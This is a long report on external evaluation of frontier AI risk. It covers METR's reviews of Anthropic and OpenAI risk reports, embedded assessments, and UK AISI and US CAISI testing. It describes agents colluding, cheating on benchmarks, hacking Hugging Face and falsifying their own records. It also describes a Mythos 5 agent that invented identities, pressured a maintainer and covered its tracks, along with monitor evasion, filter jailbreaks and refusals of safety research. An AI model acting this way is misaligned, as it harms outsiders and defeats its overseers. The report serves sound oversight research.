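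Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it later said that these experiments had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

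METR agreed with the overall conclusion both times, and neither round of changes altered it. The falling counts show that Anthropic's written argument improved under criticism. They don't measure safety, because Anthropic was revising a document about Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which people were already using.

### The survey of 16 employees

By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of a model's ability to work on its own had become too easy to be informative. The company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the software around it.

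Five of them had originally given more worrying answers, three saying that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected in March that the follow-up might have pressured them to change their answers. Selective follow-up can also correct errors in only one direction, because people who rated the model too low are not asked to reconsider.

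When METR re-examined the survey for its May review, it learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct the summary and removed the issue from its updated review. METR had also received summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case.

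The more basic problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who put it at zero, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. A 40% chance of automating a researcher's job is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk.

METR also found faults in the survey's wording. Staff could see from the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a particular safety level. A table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown this is hard. It recommended more neutral wording, more respondents, and either an answer option for a chance below 1% or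 a way for respondents to enter any percentage.

Anthropic privately gave METR other evidence, including an analysis of how Anthropic employees used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but still insufficient. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the original report, and that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information.

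The survey also covered only AI research, which Anthropic treated as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument that AI research would become automatable before, for example, work on biological weapons. Its staff lacked the expertise in weapons and hacking to look into the matter deeply, so METR could point out the missing argument but not determine whether the claim was true.

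### The reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

The misalignment argument had grown more elaborate since the pilot. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if other kinds of misalignment appeared. It split some of these claims into smaller ones so that a reviewer could examine each step. It also listed ways it might be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, change their behaviour suddenly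 as they grew, or recognise tests more often than it thought.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also had a lower opinion of its monitoring than they would have had from the public evidence alone. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and METR did not change its conclusions after the company commented on it.

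This reasoning makes the agreement less reassuring than the word "low" suggests. METR had also relied on the model's limited abilities in 2025. If limited ability is the main reason to consider a model safe, the argument weakens as models become more capable, even if nobody finds a new fault in the safeguards. The argument would then have to depend more on safeguards and training, and METR thought the evidence for them was inadequate.

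METR had much more information for the November review because it could use the private risk report and the internal data from its parallel assessment of research speed. It judged that the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research rather than, for example, more computing power. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at just under two times, with considerable uncertainty, so a slightly different reading of the evidence could change whether the models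 met the definition.

That same week, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, concluded from the published findings that the company had already met it. METR's reviewers said only that this was plausible.

The risk can be low even if the threshold has plausibly been crossed, because a developer sets an early-warning threshold so that it can act before the danger becomes serious. The disagreement over whether the threshold was crossed may still matter more in practice than one about the risk rating, because crossing a threshold can oblige a company to act. Anthropic had also revised this threshold since its February report, so the two reports used different thresholds for automated research.

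### OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss

In these reviews METR mostly criticised arguments about models that Anthropic was already using. A review before release can still change the experiments. OpenAI asked for such a review of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025 for anyone to download and alter. Once people have copies, a developer cannot withdraw the models or keep their filters in place. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst case by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" threshold.

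METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method. According to the system card that OpenAI published with the models, they together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. It added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, built a new test of that skill from material the model could not have seen, and replaced an outdated virology test. It also explained more clearly what money, data and expertise it assumed an attacker would have.

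OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations. One was to give the model many attempts at every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had already done this for some tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest. Another was to stop using one quiz on laboratory protocols to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, partly because a model might deliberately do badly on it. OpenAI kept the quiz as a useful but limited signal. The third was to judge the danger by what the model could do in absolute terms rather than by comparison with other models. OpenAI agreed that absolute measures were important where existing closed models were already highly dangerous, but kept the comparison.

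METR's *Updates* list a separate October 2025 summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. A public record of refusals is valuable because readers can judge the developer's reasons for themselves. OpenAI was more willing to improve particular tests than to change how it decided whether the results were dangerous, although changing how it decided could more easily have altered the conclusion.

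### Facts that a reviewer takes on trust

A developer can mislead a reviewer without meaning to. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the gap only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

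A reviewer reading the July account would have found nothing wrong with it, because Anthropic believed it too. The error came to light because the company had to hand over the underlying material. Outside review can therefore help even before the reviewer starts reading, but only if the reviewer asks for records as well as a description of them.

Another mistake affected an earlier risk rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter. METR had not reviewed the sections on such weapons in the February report. A review probably would not have helped, since close reading cannot reveal a fault that the company doesn't know about.

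Deliberate deception would be even harder to detect. A reviewer can check whether a company's statements are consistent with one another and with public evidence, but a careful false account could pass both checks. METR took precautions that make such an account riskier to maintain. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the checklist answers, so anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also asked about whistleblowers, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of broken commitments related to sabotage. But that answer also came from the company, and it would not include problems that employees noticed but didn't report.

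Evidence from outside the company, such as a reviewer's own tests and the public's experience with a model, depends least on the developer's honesty. METR acknowledged in March that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. But the August report also covered a model that Anthropic had not released, so there was no comparable public experience of it.

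## Assessments that outsiders build from inside access

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, it examined pathways and claims that Anthropic had chosen. In 2026 METR also began building its own assessments from material inside the companies. One covered four developers, and another covered the speed of research at Anthropic. Two METR staff also helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents.

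### Means, motive and opportunity

METR proposed the plan in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). It would assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public report on the industry. This approach would also let METR cover models still in internal use.

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Between February 16 and March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw reasoning visible. The companies also gave non-public answers about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR based the public report on the private ones it had written for each company.

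METR asked whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, inside one of these companies. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A rogue deployment requires all three, so a reader can see which of them any reassurance depends on.

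METR judged the agents' capabilities from six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of how they used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess agents' motives, METR collected real incidents of misbehaviour, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. It compared how far each agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and what it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or broke rules to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to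 gain long-term power.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The models needed written reasoning to do hard tasks, which monitors can read, and the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. But the monitors varied in quality, and a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model defeated some of them with modest effort. METR still thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

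METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. These findings are more useful than agreement that a risk is "low", because they specify what agents could not do and later events can prove them wrong. Some of the evidence still came from the companies, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

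### The speed of research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment covered only one company and one question, but in much more depth. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic shared data on each stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

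Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's claim was narrower because it covered only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny reports a wide range around the estimate.

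| What METR estimated | Best estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, against the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval); 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods |
| The same growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Two competing explanations |
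| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% | Substantial |

The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR offered two explanations for why the figure across all developers was lower than the figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is probably the better guide.

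The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, and that it cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused the gain. If the pace of research doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, research without AI would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. If the pace rose only to 1.3 times, the same 80% would mean that AI had added about a quarter of the old speed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as the pace.

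Mowshowitz points out that access to Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, he writes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so other outsiders can't check the part that matters most for forecasting.

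### The Hugging Face attack

After an incident, investigators can compare a threat model with what actually happened. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 had met on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was unethical and out of bounds, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

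Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research; both are AI safety organisations. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they had collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the agreement did not allow the investigators to assess why. OpenAI itself examined the failure of its safeguards for its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, with advisers including the security company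 CrowdStrike.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On their third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Cotra (2026) recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they discovered only on the second-to-last day how hard the agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, so a two-day investigation would have missed this.

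The investigators could not question the main model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. They also had far more text than they could read, so they used about $400,000 of free computing to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and sided with the agents too readily, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

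It is unclear whether OpenAI had foreseen such an attack, because none of the seven questions concerned its threat model. But its test wrongly assumed that the agents could not reach one another or the outside world. By June 26, agents had already gained administrator control of an internal OpenAI system and were leaving messages for one another. OpenAI later disclosed that agents in training had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

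METR's threat model was fairly accurate about motive. Its May report described agents that break rules to complete hard tasks but show no sign of a wider bid for power, which matches what the investigators saw. But even Cotra, who studies these risks for a living, was wrong about the scale, the messaging and the agents' goals. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but the agents organised joint projects that the investigators believe no single agent of similar ability could have completed.

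### The incident that Anthropic had missed

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, which dates from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable during a hacking exercise. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then got into an outside party's machine, collected login details and read one person's personal information. It had stated that it believed the outside party was part of the exercise.

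Anthropic had said that most of its hacking tests run in environments without an internet connection. In all four incidents, a configuration error had left the connection open, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, had relied on a safeguard that was not in place.

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September it had changed its view. It reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and found that Claude Mythos 5 usually continued even with clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when those signs were unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

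Anthropic says that its testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never set a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was a simulation. But it does not consider this a new kind of misalignment, because its system cards had described milder cases. Its threat model included the type of misbehaviour but not the circumstances or the severity. None of the nine pathways in its 2025 sabotage report involves a model harming a bystander while doing its assigned task. The pathways were meant to describe routes to catastrophe, so leaving out a smaller incident was not necessarily a mistake.

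The January incident also weakens some of the evidence in METR's March review of Opus 4.6, which relied partly on weeks of public use without reports of major trouble. An early version of the same model had already broken into someone's system. That version lacked the released model's safeguards, so METR's conclusion may still be right, but the lack of known incidents was less reassuring than it seemed. Inside access also does little for subjects outside an evaluator's brief. METR's researcher was inside Anthropic that same month, testing monitors, and the incident stayed hidden until August.

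Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation is much broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### The case for staying inside

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should work continuously inside AI companies. Like Apollo, they are mainly concerned with how companies use AI internally. They add that agents' permissions and surrounding systems change so often that a copy prepared for a remote reviewer may soon be out of date. They also expect on-site work to be more secure than remote access.

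They also argue that an embedded team could act faster after an incident because it would already know the systems and have its legal agreements in place. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since the investigators didn't reach their agreement with OpenAI until July 29, more than two weeks after the period they were to study had ended.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their development and use. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refuses a request should explain why. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company could redact sensitive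 information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. METR's Frontier Risk Report shows why frequency matters. It was published in the month that OpenAI's agents began using message boards in training, but its evidence had been collected two months earlier.

Under the proposal, each company would make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepts.

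### Capture, invitations and missing standards

Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to share their outlook, or may soften criticism to keep their access. METR has admitted that concern for its working relationships affected the pilot. METR also uses the access and computing that companies give it for its own research, so losing a company's goodwill would hurt that research as well as its assessments. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the pilot wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

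Charnock and colleagues propose a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor of the company they reviewed, mainly to protect trade secrets. They cite a rule that bars certain senior American bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would bar them from joining the reviewed company itself, which would give them less reason to go easy on it in the hope of a job.

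The dependence on invitations is harder to fix. OpenAI could decide which questions about the Hugging Face attack were open to investigators, and a company can decline to take part. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary system exposes willing companies to embarrassment and legal risk while shielding the rest. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order the release of an evaluator's records. To reassure companies, Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before publication. That would again let companies leave silently, as in METR's pilot, and would undermine the researchers' own case for regular public reports.

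There are also no settled standards for how much access is enough, what evaluators must disclose or which findings require escalation. METR called for clearer disclosure rules after its pilot. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that has endorsed embedded assessment, has proposed minimum conditions. Few organisations are qualified to do these assessments. The first steps in the proposed escalation route all lead to people inside the company. As the practice matures, Charnock and colleagues would add a government body to receive grave concerns that the company has failed to address.

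## Government institutes that test models against their own threat models

A government can draw on information that no AI company has. Its intelligence agencies follow particular hacking groups and would-be terrorists, and its weapons laboratories know which steps of a weapons programme most people who try fail at. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them. A company without this information is more likely to misjudge which obstacle holds attackers back.

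A state institute also has no product to sell, so it earns nothing from a low estimate of the risk, but it does answer to a government. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. An administration that wants its own companies to stay ahead may worry more about foreign hackers than about dangers whose remedies would slow those companies down.

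### From a route to harm to a test

AISI chooses subjects where the possible harm is greatest, the government has special expertise, and other testers are not already doing the same work. It then maps how a capability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could help someone attack critical infrastructure. It sets capability thresholds at the points where a model would remove an obstacle to that harm or open a new route to it. AISI eventually aims to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide in advance which results would count as crossing it. Anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can pick a level that the model did not reach.

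AISI tests hacking ability by giving the model software tools and asking it to find data hidden in a target computer system. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. Human experts also probe the models. Some work through the defined steps of a crime and see how much the model helps with each. Others start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. The second approach is less structured, but it can reveal routes missing from the threat model.

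Because developers allow little time before a release, AISI planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. If the results are worrying, AISI spends another week or two on tailored attacks and a closer reading of what the model did. If that also raises concern, experts spend several weeks on the model and may run a trial with human participants. AISI acknowledged that the automated tests might miss a danger, and the more thorough tests would then never take place.

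CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

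The American government keeps part of its threat model for hacking secret. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' advanced hacking ability. When a model passes the classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the first outside partners receive the model. Thirty days would probably be enough for the first two of AISI's tiers, but perhaps not for the third.

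Developers cannot train their models to pass secret tests, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, because these centres do not depend on AI developers for money. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

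### What the published tests found

The UK and US governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. That November they published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one of OpenAI's o1. The evaluations showed that two governments could test the same commercial model before its release, though the models are now only of historical interest.

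AISI's earlier results quickly became outdated as models improved. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, citing AISI's review of two years of testing, reports that the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

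Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated takeover of a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to The New Stack's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks. AISI cautioned that the Mythos results apply to weakly defended systems. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a model can link many steps without human help, but much weaker evidence that it could defeat a company whose staff monitor the network.

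Cheating may also have inflated some of these scores, as it did in METR's test of GPT-5.4. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

AISI has also measured how soon attackers could get the same help elsewhere, which a single developer has little reason to study. It found in July that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A joint test with CAISI found that another downloadable model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models. These results affect any estimate of the harm that one company's model adds. If attackers can download an equally capable model a few months later, a developer's filters give defenders only those few months to fix their systems.

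Testing for misalignment is harder, because the tester has to find out what a model will do given the chance to misbehave, as well as what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research. They found no confirmed case, though two of the models frequently refused to help with the research. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate sabotage, but refusals also delay safety research, and a threat model that covers only secret sabotage would omit them.

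### Flaws in safeguards, and repairs

Government testing had its clearest effect on the developers in 2025, when both institutes attacked the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The testers received early versions of the company's filters, descriptions of how they worked, a list of known weaknesses, and the score a filter gave each attempt. Anthropic also supplied models with every level of protection, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then improve it until it got past the full defences.

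The institutes found several ways past the filters. Some disguised a request, and some misled the filter about its context. Anthropic patched these. One attack, however, worked across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic decided that blocking only that method would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it restructured its safeguards instead. The institutes also pointed out where Anthropic might need more evidence to support its threat models, although the company did not specify which threat models.

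AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its rules, and retraining some of its filters. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

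AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of the tests, an attack that worked on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off its system for banning suspicious users during the tests. Bans would make a real attack harder, but an attacker with a supply of new accounts could spread the work among them, and a threat model should include such an attacker.

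The biological tests treated the user as the attacker, but CAISI examined attacks on users of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for them. The testers found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

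These companies acted faster on a working attack than Anthropic usually did on METR's objections to its written arguments. A company has little to dispute once an attack has succeeded, whereas it can debate a criticism of an assumption over several rounds of correspondence. The repairs were also fairly limited. Neither company reported that the findings had delayed a release or changed a capability threshold.

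Most of this account comes from the companies the institutes were testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short statements that refer readers to the companies' posts. Even AISI's judgment that OpenAI's safeguards had improved appeared in OpenAI's post. Both companies admitted real weaknesses, which makes their accounts more credible, but readers cannot tell whether they left out weaknesses they had failed to fix.

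### Nuclear weapons

A company cannot build a full threat model for nuclear weapons because governments classify the important details of weapon design. A developer cannot collect those details to write realistic tests or show them to its staff. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, which began assessing Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024.

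In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter developed with the agency and American national laboratories. The government provided indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic used these to build the filter, which sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time in preliminary tests. This let the company use some of the government's knowledge without receiving the secrets behind it.

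This division of labour is sensible, but it reverses the usual roles of developer and reviewer. Anthropic can check whether its filter follows the indicators, but both Anthropic and any outside evaluator without a security clearance have to trust the government that the indicators cover the routes that matter.

### The British test that reached real people

In July 2026, an AISI test caused a security incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure the models' full ability, and had left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools. In ten attempts, agents used the connection to act against real people and organisations.

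AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

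Nine of the 43 attempts with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one continuous effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on what it had left.

AISI had prepared for people who might use a model to hack, but much less for a model that would attack outsiders to finish its task. With earlier models, it had accepted the risk of an open connection and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because training seemed to have made such an instruction unnecessary. A mistake in the instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Other agents misbehaved even though they had the information they needed, so the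 mistake does not fully explain what happened.

Two warnings came before the agents' activity, which began on July 25. On July 21, AISI published its finding about widespread cheating and OpenAI disclosed a comparable incident. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. AISI had expected some risk, but not behaviour this severe.

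AISI's staff noticed the problem on July 28, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then the activity had gone on for about three days, and AISI had no monitor watching the agents as they worked. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agent from succeeding.

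AISI disclosed the incident a week after discovering it and asked METR to review it independently. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. It also searched its earlier work for similar behaviour. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, reported that this search had covered around 40,000 transcripts. AISI has no product to protect, so it could perhaps be franker than a company. But its error was much like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also relied on assumptions about what their agents could reach or would do.

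AISI went on to study the pathway that the incident had revealed. On September 28 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than the company's previous models. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the original scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unconnected person, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This makes it harder to attribute the attacks simply to a belief that the target was imaginary. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work.

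### Who tests first

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, "because they're American companies".

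Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and offered it only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. METR, a nonprofit, evaluated Mythos 5.1 before its release, so for a time it had better access to the model than the UK government did.

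The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the US administration had reversed the request and that companies could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times carried the story from Reuters as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the evidence for the reversal is somewhat weaker than for the original request. The reversal also only allows companies to share their models and does not require them to.

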